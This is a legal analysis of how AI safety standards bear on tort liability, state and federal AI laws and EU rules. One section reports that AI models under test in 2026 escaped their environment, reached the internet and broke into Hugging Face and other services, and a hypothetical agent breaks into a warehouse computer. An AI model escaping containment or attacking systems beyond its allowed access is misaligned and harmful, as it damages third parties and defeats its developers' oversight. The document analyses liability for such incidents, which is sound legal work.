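The decisions Fryc cites do not support this. For negligence, he relies on *Elledge v. Richland/Lexington School District Five* (2000), a South Carolina case about a child hurt on a school playground, and *Cook v. Royal Caribbean Cruises* (2012), a Florida case against a cruise line. Both support the general rule that industry standards and advisory guidelines can be evidence of reasonable care. But NIST published the AI RMF in 2023, so neither court could have used it. Fryc cites *Garcia* only as an example of chatbot litigation.

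Later in the article, Fryc makes the weaker claim that courts *can* use such frameworks and that the frameworks *can* become critical evidence, which is correct. He then goes too far again by suggesting that following NIST or ISO standards could decide most strict liability cases about AI. Hurwitz and Lu found that courts almost never treat compliance as conclusive. Their two early examples of AI litigation are *Garcia* and the Tesla marketing case, and neither shows a court relying on the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001.

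A judge may well have admitted one of these documents without attracting notice, since many trial rulings are never published. But admitting the AI RMF would only make it evidence. To support Fryc's stronger claim, a court would have to treat the framework as the measure of reasonable care, a sharp break from how courts have handled much older standards.

Fryc says that courts considering punitive damages usually look favorably on companies that follow industry standards, but he lists three exceptions from the 1990s and 2000s. In one, a manufacturer had resisted safer designs to save money. In another, a company knew about a remaining risk and neither fixed it nor warned anyone. These decisions suggest that an AI developer outside Florida should not expect a certificate to protect it from punitive damages if its own staff had reported a serious danger. They are not from Florida, so they don't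 rebut the Chamber's argument in *Benavides*.

### When a model under test attacks someone else

In mid-July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later disclosed that several other public services had been breached. Anthropic then began disclosing the four break-ins by its own models.

Hugging Face had not sued by the end of July. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said it would not take legal action "at this time", according to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026). He may have had business reasons, but the claim might also have been small. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, describes the reported loss of data, which were answers to a hacking benchmark, as fairly benign. The cost of investigating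 a break-in might also count as a purely financial loss, which is harder to recover in negligence. Delangue did not rule out suing later, and plaintiffs usually have at least two years to file.

If a human employee of OpenAI had broken in as part of the job, the company would be liable for the wrongdoing even if its managers had been careful. Law professor Gabriel Weil, quoted by eNCA, says the law treats an AI agent very differently, at least for now. A victim would therefore have to show that OpenAI itself was careless. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, concludes that the law has no clear answer.

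OpenAI's first defense would probably be that nobody could have foreseen the escape. Ryan Calo, another law professor quoted by eNCA, thinks the first company to face such a lawsuit could point to the lack of precedent. He thinks later companies could not, because proving foreseeability "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen." Even the first company might struggle, because negligence law generally requires only that the kind of harm be foreseeable, not the exact way it happens. Developers test whether models can hack because they think the models might be able to, so a break-in during the test is an obvious risk.

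The harder issue is what a careful company would have done. Matthew Tokson, a third law professor whom eNCA quotes, calls the standard of care "all a bit unwritten" for this kind of accident. A plaintiff could divide the precautions into containing the model and noticing when containment fails. Anthropic reported that its models had been told they were in a simulation but that a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Checking a test network's connections is a familiar and fairly cheap precaution. Porcaro cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took almost a week to discover that its models had attacked Hugging Face, which had already called in the FBI. A jury could find that delay troubling even without an AI standard.

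Existing cybersecurity standards could help when no standard directly applies. Hurwitz and Lu note that courts sometimes let an expert rely on an equivalent standard in that situation, if the expert explains why it fits. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework covers detecting and responding to attacks, and an expert could apply the same ideas to an attack that starts inside the company's own test. The defense would answer that the framework was mainly meant to protect an organization from intruders, not strangers from the organization's software.

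Porcaro would avoid most of this argument by treating advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity. Under the rule for such activities, which courts have applied to blasting with explosives, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Following a testing standard would then be no defense to liability. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne also questions whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk from AI agents.

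The 2026 incidents are not ideal examples for strict liability. Courts usually reserve it for activities that carry a high risk of physical harm even when everyone is careful, and stolen benchmark answers are not physical harm. A misconfigured network and a week's delay in noticing an attack also suggest that more care would have helped. The case would be stronger if a model escaped from a well-designed, closely monitored test and damaged a hospital's equipment.

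Companies can prepare for negligence claims by keeping better records. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy advises companies that use autonomous systems to document their risk controls, because jurors may see unexpected behavior as foreseeable and as evidence that the safeguards were inadequate. A dated record of who checked the network before a test and what they found would be more persuasive than a general policy that tests should be isolated.

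### The Public Citizen suit

The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed a different kind of lawsuit in San Francisco on November 12, 2026. They sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to stop the companies from developing more advanced models. According to Claims Journal, an insurance publication, the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

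This avoids a basic limit of negligence, which compensates people only after they have been harmed. California's Unfair Competition Law lets a court order a business to stop an unfair practice, but it does not provide damages. To sue under it, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. California's highest court held in 2023 that an organization can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to respond to a practice that threatens its mission, so the nonprofits may be able to sue even though no model has injured them.

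A judge, not a jury, would decide the claim. California courts have used several tests of unfairness toward consumers, and one weighs the harm from a practice against its usefulness. Under that test, technical standards could matter much as they do in negligence cases. The companies could present their testing as evidence that they had reduced the risk. The nonprofits could respond by citing NIST's advice to stop development safely when a system presents an unacceptable risk, although NIST lets each organization decide which risks are unacceptable.

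The nonprofits would also need to propose an order that a court could enforce. An order to stop building "the most advanced" models would lead to arguments about which models it covered, and an order to develop AI "reasonably" would be too vague to enforce, like the FTC's order against LabMD. A judge who did not want to order a complete halt might require specific tests before each new training run, and would then need a document specifying them.

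## Laws that turn a standard into a defense or a duty

A legislature can decide in advance how much a standard proves, instead of leaving that to a judge and jury. Lawmakers have done this for cars, computer security and, most recently, AI. The table lists the five main legal effects they can choose from, from weakest to strongest.

| Legal effect | What it does | Example | Whom it mainly helps |
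|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | Makes a company publish how it uses standards | California's 2025 law on frontier AI | Plaintiffs, who get evidence |
| Rebuttable presumption | Makes the court draw a conclusion from proven compliance unless the other side disproves it | Texas's 2003 product liability law | Defendants |
| Safe harbor | Protects a defendant that followed a named standard | Ohio's 2018 cybersecurity law | Defendants |
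| Negligence per se | Treats the violation of a safety statute or regulation as a breach | *Martin v. Herzog* (1920) | Plaintiffs |
| Preemption | Lets federal law displace a state claim altogether | *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) | Defendants |

The ranking reflects how much each effect limits what the jury can decide. It is only approximate, because a safe harbor with many exceptions may protect a company less than a presumption that is nearly impossible to rebut.

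### A seat standard that a lawn chair could pass

Texas courts presume that a manufacturer is not liable for a product's design if the design met mandatory federal safety standards that governed the risk. The injured person can rebut the presumption by proving either that the standards were inadequate, because they left people exposed to unreasonable risks, or that the manufacturer withheld or misrepresented information relevant to the government's assessment of the standards.

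Ben and Kristi Reavis had stopped their 2002 Lexus in Dallas traffic when an SUV hit it from behind at about 45 miles an hour. The front seats gave way, and the parents slid backwards until their heads struck their two small children, who suffered skull fractures and permanent brain injuries. Toyota, which makes Lexus, presented evidence that the design met or exceeded every applicable federal standard. The jury still found it liable, and the trial judge ordered Toyota Motor Corporation to pay $98.7 million in compensation and $95.2 million in punitive damages.

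*Toyota Motor Sales, U.S.A., Inc. v. Reavis* (Nowell, 2021) explains why the Dallas Court of Appeals upheld that judgment. The federal standard for seatbacks required a strength of 3,300 inch-pounds, and the family's expert showed the jury videos of a lawn chair and a banquet chair passing the test. The standard had not changed significantly since 1967. Toyota had exceeded it by over 600%, and its own expert agreed that the standard, in isolation, had proven inadequate. Toyota argued that the family had to discredit every applicable standard, including those for seat belts. The court disagreed, because the seats and belts worked together and one inadequate standard was enough.

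The family also used the other route, arguing that Toyota had misrepresented relevant information. In 2016 Toyota told two senators that it had a "long and robust safety culture", although it had admitted two years earlier to misleading customers about sudden acceleration. One of its internal documents listed the delay of federal safety rules as a "win". The court thought a jury could reasonably conclude that Toyota had misrepresented the information.

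*Reavis* shows how a plaintiff can rebut the presumption, but it is not a safe precedent. The parties jointly asked the Supreme Court of Texas to end the case, and in its *Orders Pronounced January 7, 2022* (2022) the court set aside both lower courts' judgments without considering the merits.

In 2024, the same court made the presumption much harder to rebut. Sarah Milburn was in the middle seat of the third row of a Honda minivan. The seat belt came down from the ceiling and had a detachable anchor so that the seat could fold flat. The anchor was unlatched, and she buckled the belt in a way that left her lap unrestrained. When the minivan crashed, the shoulder strap caught her neck and left her quadriplegic. When her lawyers asked 53 people to fasten an unanchored belt in the same seat, 50 did it wrong. A jury assessed about $37 million in damages and found the federal seat-belt standard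 inadequate.

The court ruled for Honda by seven votes to two in *American Honda Motor Co., Inc. v. Sarah Milburn*. Lehrmann reasoned that a plaintiff must always prove that the design was defective, so the presumption would have no effect if the same proof also rebutted it. A plaintiff therefore needs evidence about the standard itself. She might show that regulators ignored the risk, looked only at cost, or weighed the relevant factors badly. She might also show that new technology or injury data had made the standard inadequate by the time the product was made.

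Milburn had no such evidence. Regulators had considered the risk of misuse and required a key-like tool to detach the belt so that nobody would release it by accident. One of her experts had not read the standard or its history. The other disagreed with the regulators' conclusion but did not address all the tradeoffs behind it. The dissent, in a passage reproduced by FindLaw, objected that the majority's requirements "would be impossible to satisfy" and that they made the presumption conclusive in practice.

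That probably goes too far, since the majority left several routes open. But the Reavis family would have a harder time today. The lawn chair evidence suggests that the seat standard is weak, and the standard's age suggests that it is outdated. After *Milburn*, the family would also have to address the regulators' reasons for leaving it unchanged.

An AI developer that followed the AI RMF could not use the Texas presumption, because the presumption requires a *mandatory* federal standard. The standard must also govern the risk that caused the harm. Lehrmann contrasted Milburn's case with *Kia Motors v. Ruiz* (2014), in which an airbag failed to deploy. Kia had passed the federal crash tests, but these measured how well airbags protect people when they deploy, so the presumption did not apply. By the same reasoning, passing a mandatory test of whether a model gives dangerous chemistry advice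 should not protect a developer whose model breaks into a computer.

Ten other states have a similar presumption for products that meet government standards, according to Lehrmann, but only Kansas and Oklahoma explain how to rebut it. In Kansas, a plaintiff can rebut it by proving that a reasonably prudent seller could and would have taken additional precautions. This test is close to ordinary negligence, so the presumption protects a company much less there than in Texas.

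### Ohio's safe harbor and its successors

Ohio gives businesses a stronger incentive to follow voluntary standards. The Ohio Revised Code's *Chapter 1354* provides an affirmative defense, which the defendant must prove, against tort claims that poor security led to a data breach. *Section 1354.02 Safe harbor requirements* (2018) requires a business seeking the defense to "create, maintain, and comply with" a written cybersecurity program, so having written policies without following them is not enough.

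Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Section 1354.03 Reasonable conformance*, the program must reasonably conform to the current version of a recognized framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, NIST SP 800-171 or the CIS Controls. When a standards body revises a framework, businesses have a year to conform to the new version. What the law requires also depends on a business's size and resources, and on how sensitive its information is.

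The defense covers tort claims but not others, such as breach of contract. It may also be less certain than it looks. An Ohio business that relies on NIST's framework has to prove that it reasonably conformed to it, but FTC staff had said that there is no such thing as complying with the framework. Suppose a retailer has a thorough written program but leaves a default password on one server. The customers' lawyer will argue that the retailer did not comply with its own program, and the retailer will argue that no program is perfect. Both sides could then call the same experts they would have called in an ordinary negligence trial.

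Other states have adopted the idea, but the protection varies. Utah (2021) and Iowa (2023) also offer an affirmative defense. Connecticut (2021) protects a business that follows a recognized framework from punitive damages only, and not if the business was grossly negligent. Texas (2025) offers similar protection to businesses with fewer than 250 employees, with lighter requirements for the smallest ones. Florida's legislature passed a bill with broader protection in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

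Connecticut's version seems best suited to a process standard. A company that made a serious effort to manage a risk has a good argument against being punished, even if it should still compensate the people it hurt.

### When breaking a rule is enough

A standard helps a plaintiff most when breaking it establishes negligence, a rule called negligence per se. The classic example is *Martin v. Herzog*, a 1920 decision of New York's highest court. William Martin was driving a buggy at night without the lights that a statute required when a car hit the buggy and killed him. The trial judge told the jurors that they could treat the missing lights as some evidence of Martin's own negligence, but did not have to. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that this instruction was wrong because leaving off the lights without an excuse was "negligence in itself", which the jury had no power to forgive. The driver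 still had to show that the missing lights had contributed to the collision.

Courts apply the rule only if the statute was meant to protect people like the victim from the kind of harm that occurred. The rule's strength also varies by state. In California, a violation creates a presumption of negligence, which the defendant can rebut by showing that it did what a reasonable person trying to obey the law would have done.

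Violating a voluntary standard can establish negligence per se only after a legislature or agency makes the standard binding, as OSHA did with the ANSI crane code on construction sites. Even then, states disagree about whether breaking a federal workplace rule is negligence per se or only evidence of negligence. No federal regulation currently requires AI developers to meet a particular testing standard, so a plaintiff who wants to argue negligence per se against a developer has to look to the new state laws.

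### The missing airbag

Preemption removes the jury's decision completely. In 1992 Alexis Geier was badly injured when her 1987 Honda Accord hit a tree. The car had seat belts but no airbag, and she claimed that Honda should have installed one. When the car was made, the federal safety standard let carmakers choose among airbags, automatic seat belts and other "passive" devices that protect people who don't buckle up. It phased these devices in, starting with 10% of each company's new cars.

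In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Company, Inc* (Breyer, 2000), the US Supreme Court ruled against Geier by five votes to four, holding that a state-law duty to install airbags would conflict with the federal plan. Regulators had deliberately sought a mix of devices because they wanted to learn which worked best and feared a public backlash against compulsory airbags, which were expensive and could injure children. Congress had written that compliance with a safety standard does not exempt anyone from liability under common law, but the court held that a lawsuit still could not go ahead if it would defeat the regulation's purpose.

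Eleven years later, the U.S. Supreme Court limited *Geier* in *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America, Inc.* (2011). Thanh Williamson died in a head-on crash while wearing a lap belt in a rear aisle seat of a Mazda minivan. Her husband and daughter, who had shoulder belts, survived. The federal standard let Mazda install either type in her seat. The court allowed the family's lawsuit because giving manufacturers that choice was not an important goal of the regulation. Regulators had thought that shoulder belts were safer and had declined to require them in those seats mainly because of the cost. The court noted that many safety rules reflect a judgment about cost. If that were enough for preemption, no agency could set a minimum and leave the rest to tort law.

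The two decisions suggest how a federal AI standard might affect lawsuits. Suppose regulators let developers choose between two safety tests because requiring both would be expensive. A plaintiff could probably still argue that a careful developer would have run both. But if regulators offered the choice because they wanted different companies to try different tests so that everyone could learn which worked, the developer would have a good argument that federal law preempts the plaintiff's claim. NIST's AI RMF would not preempt the claim, because voluntary advice does not give anyone a federal right to choose.

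### What the state AI laws do

Colorado passed the most ambitious state AI law in 2024. It would have required deployers, the businesses that use AI systems to make important decisions about people, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. As Fryc explains, deployers' risk-management programs would have had to align with the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognized framework. A company would also have had a defense against liability if it discovered its own violation, for example through adversarial testing, fixed it, and otherwise complied with one of these frameworks.

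The Colorado law never took effect. After complaints about its complexity and a lawsuit by the AI company xAI, the governor signed a replacement on May 14, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the new law drops the risk-management duties and concentrates on notices, explanations and human review. The new law does not mention either framework, and it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, unless a court blocks it.

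Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, bans a short list of deliberate misuses, such as building a system to encourage people to harm themselves. A company has a defense if it discovers its own violation through testing, whether or not it follows a recognized framework. It also has a defense if it discovers the violation through an internal review and complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or a similar framework. Fryc describes the defense as one for companies that comply with a recognized framework, but compliance alone is not enough. The defense is sensible because it gives companies a reason to look for their own mistakes.

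California and New York took a lighter approach. Their laws require large frontier developers, the companies that build the most powerful models, to publish a safety framework that describes how they incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". Neither law names a document that developers must follow. However, California also requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes, so a voluntary test can become compulsory for a company that promises to run it. The penalty for a violation is up to $1 million.

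Montana's law is the narrowest. A business that uses AI to control critical infrastructure, such as part of a power system, must have a risk-management policy that considers the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or a similar framework.

| Law | Role of standards | Who enforces it | Effect on private lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 (never in force) | A duty for deployers and part of a defense | Attorney general | No private claim; the defense covered only the attorney general's actions |
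| Colorado, 2026 | None | Attorney general | No private claim; divides fault between developer and deployer in discrimination suits |
| Texas | Part of a defense | Attorney general | No private claim and no defense to a tort suit |
| California | Developers disclose how they use them | Attorney general | No private claim over the framework, but it may be evidence |
| New York | Developers disclose how they use them | Attorney general | The same as in California |
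| Montana | Businesses must consider them | No special penalty | No private claim, but the policy may be evidence |

None of these laws makes following an AI standard a defense to an ordinary negligence claim. A Texas developer that follows NIST's profile closely may have a good defense against a suit by the state's attorney general, but if an injured person sues, it may still have to persuade a jury that it was careful.

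The disclosure laws may matter more in court than the defenses. If Alder, the invented developer whose agent broke into a warehouse's computer, had promised in a published framework to test for break-ins, the owner's lawyer could have read the promise to the jury. The lawyer might also argue that breaking the promise was negligence per se, because California law required Alder to keep it. That argument would be difficult to make because the legislature aimed the law at catastrophes, which it defined as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, not at losses like the owner's $900,000 worth of spoiled food.

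### Bills that would protect companies that test

Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would go further and protect companies from private lawsuits. All were pending when Fryc surveyed them in March 2026. They would give a developer a safe harbor from product liability claims if it carried out "testing, evaluation, verification, validation, and auditing" consistent with industry best practices. The developer would also have to give the state attorney general a data sheet that covered:

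- the system's intended uses
- the data used for training, including its sources and volume
- the foreseeable risks it identified and what it did about them
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and how it responded

Deployers would only have to adopt a risk-management framework that incorporates outside standards.

The data sheet is the best part of these bills, because a developer would have to write down what it found before anyone sued. The weakness is the phrase "industry best practices", because the bills don't specify whose practices count or what happens when companies disagree. Alder had tested its model, but not with the boundary test that two of its five competitors used. The parties would have argued over whether its testing was consistent with best practices, much as they had over reasonable care. But if Alder had won that argument, the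 owner could have lost any product liability claim without a jury considering whether the missing test was worth its cost.

A legislature could avoid some of this uncertainty by naming the documents itself. Under a Washington State bill, a company that follows the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 would be presumed to conform to the statute. A New York bill would let the state's attorney general designate acceptable standards in addition to the AI RMF. Naming a document makes the rule clearer, but the two usually named, the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, are process standards, so a company could follow either one without running any particular test.

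### Dean Ball's private certifiers

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes letting several private organizations write the standards and check compliance. A government commission would license these certifiers, which would have to be technically competent and independent of the industry. AI developers could choose whether to join, and a certifier would audit each member every year. In return, a certified developer would be immune from tort claims over harm caused by other people's misuse of its models.

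The protection would not apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and a certifier could withdraw it from a developer that ignored the standards. Ball also proposes a more unusual safeguard against lax certifiers, under which every developer a certifier had approved would lose its protection if the commission revoked that certifier's license for negligence. A careful developer would therefore have a reason to avoid a certifier with careless clients.

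This might work with many developers and certifiers. But with six leading developers and perhaps two certifiers, revoking one certifier's license could expose half the industry at once, so the commission might be reluctant to do it.

Ball argues that tort law is a poor way to handle misuse of a technology that almost everyone will use. People can't sue an electricity company because a criminal used its power, and he thinks AI will be just as basic. He also objects that under tort law, the first serious AI standards would come from judges and juries with no particular expertise, in whatever cases reached them. Lawsuits are also expensive, and by his account only about half the money awarded in tort litigation reaches the victims.

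His argument about foreseeability is less convincing. He says that intelligence is involved in everything people do, so it is hard to name a misuse that an AI developer could not foresee, and the developer's liability might therefore have no limit. But negligence requires more than foreseeability. If no reasonable precaution would have prevented the injury, the developer should not have to pay, however easy the misuse was to predict.

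Ball's earlier Hyperdimensional essay, *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, considered a safe harbor for companies that meet industry best practices, and a system in which AI companies and their customers divide risk by contract. One reader replied that the essay missed the central question of what a negligent developer owes an injured person who never signed a contract with the developer.

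The reply also applies to the plan for private certifiers. Suppose a thief uses a certified model to steal $10 million from a hospital and has only $100,000 left, and a jury would have held the developer 40% responsible for leaving out an obvious safeguard. Under ordinary law, in a state where each defendant pays its own share, the hospital could recover $4 million from the developer and $100,000 from the thief. Under Ball's plan it would recover only the $100,000, unless it could prove something worse than ordinary negligence. The hospital never agreed to this arrangement, and its only benefit may be a lower chance of the theft.

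Another reader pointed out that carmakers already follow detailed international safety standards for software, partly so that they can sell in Europe. American manufacturers complain that they still get sued at home. This is consistent with the ordinary American rule, under which complying with a standard is evidence of reasonable care but not a complete defense.

Ball suggests two softer versions. The immunity could stop above some level of harm, such as $500 million in property damage, or certification could create a rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care. The presumption would be fairer to victims, but *Milburn* shows that the drafters would have to say how a plaintiff could rebut it. Plaintiffs already have to prove carelessness, so the presumption would add very little if ordinary proof of carelessness could rebut it.

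Ball's plan would still let people sue a developer for harm caused by its own use of a model. Victims could sue, for example, if a model escaped from an internal test and attacked strangers, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026.

### Proposals in Congress

Those attacks helped turn Congress's attention to liability. At the end of September 2026, senators from both parties proposed civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They argued that liability would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, names the sponsors of the resulting bill as Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat.

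On October 7, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee presented a framework for catastrophic AI risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

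Testing standards would keep their present role under these liability proposals only if plaintiffs still had to prove carelessness.

Other proposals would limit state AI laws. A bipartisan House draft from June would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would override state AI laws, impose a federal duty of care on AI companies, and let the government block unsafe models.

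A ban on state laws that target AI would threaten the California and New York disclosure laws, but probably not negligence suits, because negligence law applies to everyone. But *Geier* shows that a federal safety rule can block a lawsuit that Congress never expressly barred. Unless Congress says clearly what should happen to tort claims, courts may take years to settle the question.

House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that they are preparing legislation on company liability and on independent testing of advanced systems. If Congress required independent testing, someone would have to specify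 the tests, so NIST or a private standards body could soon be writing binding rules instead of voluntary ones.

### Europe's presumption of conformity

The European Union has already built technical standards into its main AI law, the AI Act. The Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control medical devices, to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level, among other things. European standards bodies are supposed to turn these broad requirements into detailed standards, known as harmonized standards.

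Under Article 40 of the EU AI Act, authorities must presume that a system meets the legal requirements if it conforms to a harmonized standard. The presumption applies only once the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has published a reference to the standard in the EU's official journal. It covers only the requirements that the standard covers, so conforming to a cybersecurity standard creates no presumption about accuracy. A company may choose not to follow the standard, but it must then show in some other way that it meets the requirements.

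An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give a company this presumption, because the Act addresses the risks a particular system poses to people's health, safety and rights. The European committee has therefore been writing a separate quality management standard for the Act.

The work has taken much longer than planned. The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025, and the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In October 2025 the standards bodies agreed to let some drafts skip the final vote. The following month the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules until standards and other support were ready, but no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

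Developers of general-purpose models have had their own obligations since August 2025. Until a harmonized standard exists, they can use a code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing the code gives regulators a specific set of promises to check, but it does not create the presumption of conformity that following a harmonized standard would.

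### The new European product liability rules

The AI Act's presumption concerns regulators. Injured people will rely more on the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. The directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Liability is strict, so a claimant has to prove a defect and causation but not carelessness.

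A court must presume that a product was defective if the claimant shows that it violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. For example, if an AI system for reading scans misses a tumor and the patient shows that the developer never met the AI Act's accuracy requirement, she does not need an expert to identify the flaw in the model. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption by proving that the product was not defective. The court also presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses to disclose evidence as ordered. It can presume a defect or causation when the technology makes proof excessively difficult, provided the claimant shows that the defect or the causal link is likely.

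The Texas law works in the opposite direction, creating a presumption in the manufacturer's favor when a product complies. The directive has no equivalent. Under the directive, a court considers safety requirements when deciding whether a product was as safe as people are entitled to expect, but a product can meet all of them and still be defective.

A manufacturer has a defense if the law itself required the feature that made the product defective. Following a harmonized standard would not normally qualify, because the manufacturer could have met the legal requirement another way. The manufacturer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although countries may restrict this defense. This defense depends on what anyone knew, so a developer that followed the industry's usual tests could still lose if published research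 had already described the problem.

Conforming to a harmonized standard would still be useful evidence, because it would make it harder for the claimant to show a violation of the AI Act and so get the presumption of a defect. But departing from the standard would not create that presumption by itself, because the standard, unlike the Act's requirements, is voluntary.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and they can't recover for damage to property used exclusively for business. The warehouse owner in the Alder example would therefore have to rely on national law, which in most of Europe means proving fault. A family whose food spoiled because the same agent had switched off their freezer could claim under the directive.

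## How legal weight could speed up safety practice

Lawsuits compensate people after an accident, but the prospect of being sued can also change what a company does beforehand. If a published standard makes carelessness easier to prove, companies that fall short have a reason to meet it before anyone gets hurt. The best evidence that the law can work this way comes from American medicine, where doctors could copy better practices from elsewhere in the country.

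### How the incentive would work

The argument has five steps:

1. A standards body publishes a precaution, so companies can hardly claim that nobody knew of it or that it was impractical.
2. An injured person can then prove more cheaply that leaving it out was careless.
3. Companies that leave it out expect to pay more in damages.
4. Insurers and customers, who don't want to share those losses, ask for proof that a company follows the standard.
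5. The companies that were behind adopt the precaution.

Suppose a safety test costs $400,000, and skipping it adds two percentage points to the chance of a $40 million accident. The added expected loss is $800,000, so under Hand's formula a careful company runs the test. But a company that thinks only about its own money compares the cost of the test with what it expects to pay in court. If victims sue half the time and win 40% of their suits, the company expects to pay only 20% of the added loss, or $160,000, so it saves money by skipping the test.

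Now suppose a published standard recommends the test, and as a result victims sue 80% of the time and win 70% of their suits. The company's expected payment rises to $448,000, so running the test becomes cheaper than skipping it. The company bears more of the loss, though the accident is no more likely or harmful than before.

This works only if the standard is precise. NIST's advice to test AI systems before deployment would barely improve a victim's chances in court, because nearly every developer tests something. In data-breach suits, according to Fathom, an AI governance organization, plaintiffs allege, for example, that the company had no firewall or antivirus software, ignored known vulnerabilities, encrypted data badly or told its customers too late. An outsider can check all of these, but AI testing has few equivalents so far.

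Victims also have to be able to sue and to prove causation. Someone who lost only money may have no negligence claim, and a company may prefer not to sue a developer it does business with. Causation is especially hard to prove when the skipped test often misses faults. If a test would catch a dangerous fault only one time in five, a victim can't show that running it would probably have prevented the accident. The developer therefore expects to pay nothing for skipping the test, even though running it would prevent a fifth of such accidents.

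Finally, the company needs enough money to pay damages. In the example, a developer worth $10 million can't lose more than that, so it would expect to pay only about $112,000 and would skip the test despite the standard. Even a very large developer could be unable to pay in full after a catastrophe. Kierans and colleagues make a similar point about nuclear power. A 1957 US law caps liability for an accident at the most insurance the industry can get, but an accident could do more harm than the cap covers.

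The incentive is also weaker if careful companies face nearly as many lawsuits as careless ones, because being careful then saves them less. *The Analysis of Medical Malpractice Litigation Related to Diagnosis of Headache*, a study of Japanese cases, cites earlier research in which the filing of malpractice suits correlated poorly with actual negligence.

Fathom objects that verdicts come too late to guide AI companies. A jury might have to decide whether the tests a developer chose ten years earlier were reasonable, and by then the field will have changed so much that the answer probably won't help anyone choose tests. This is a good objection to relying on verdicts alone, but a published standard partly answers it, because a company can read the standard as soon as it comes out and ask its lawyers how a jury might use it. The lawyers will still be guessing until courts have decided some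 cases.

### When states changed the rule for doctors

For much of the twentieth century, American states judged doctors by the customs of other doctors in the same area. According to an appendix to Frakes's study of malpractice standards, the traditional version of this "locality rule" also required a patient to find a local doctor willing to testify. During the second half of the century, most states switched to a national standard. Because medical practice varied greatly between regions, the switch changed the legal standard many doctors had to meet, but not the penalties.

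In *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior* (2013), Frakes used these changes to study how doctors respond to a legal standard. He looked at how often doctors in each state used treatments and diagnostic procedures, mainly for childbirth and heart disease. After a state adopted a national standard, the gap between its rates and the national rates shrank by 30% to 50%. In *Do Physicians Respond to Liability Standards?* (2015), Frakes and colleagues found that local surgery rates also moved toward national rates, especially in rural counties.

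This is good evidence that doctors changed their practice, but it doesn't show that patients were better off. Suppose doctors deliver 15% of babies by cesarean section in one state and 35% in another, and the national rate is 25%. Closing 40% of each state's gap with the national rate would move the two states to 19% and 31%. Whether either change is good depends on how many of the mothers needed the operation, and if the national practice is a bad one, convergence spreads it.

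Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality*, therefore looked at the quality of care. An earlier draft, *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Healthcare Quality?* (2015), gives the details. Frakes and Jena used hospital records from 1977 to 2005, when roughly 16 states switched to a national standard, and compared changes in those states with changes elsewhere. They also separated the states that had started with worse care than the national average from those with better care. A national standard required more than the local one had in the first group, and arguably less in the second.

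| Measure | Change in states that began with worse care | Change in states that began with better care |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital from selected conditions, such as heart attacks | −7% | +5% |
| Avoidable hospital stays | −42% | −1% |
| Injuries to mothers in childbirth | −33% | +5% |
| Preventable delivery complications | −33% | +12% |

These figures come from the draft's simplest model, converted from logarithms to percentages. The draft reports larger improvements, up to 54.5%, because it treats the logarithms themselves as percentages. On every measure, a fall means better care.

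The improvements in the first group are large. These states had not been catching up before they changed the rule, which makes it more likely that the change caused the improvements. However, when Frakes and Jena allowed each state to have its own long-term trend, the results for deaths and for injuries to mothers were no longer statistically significant, while the other two still were.

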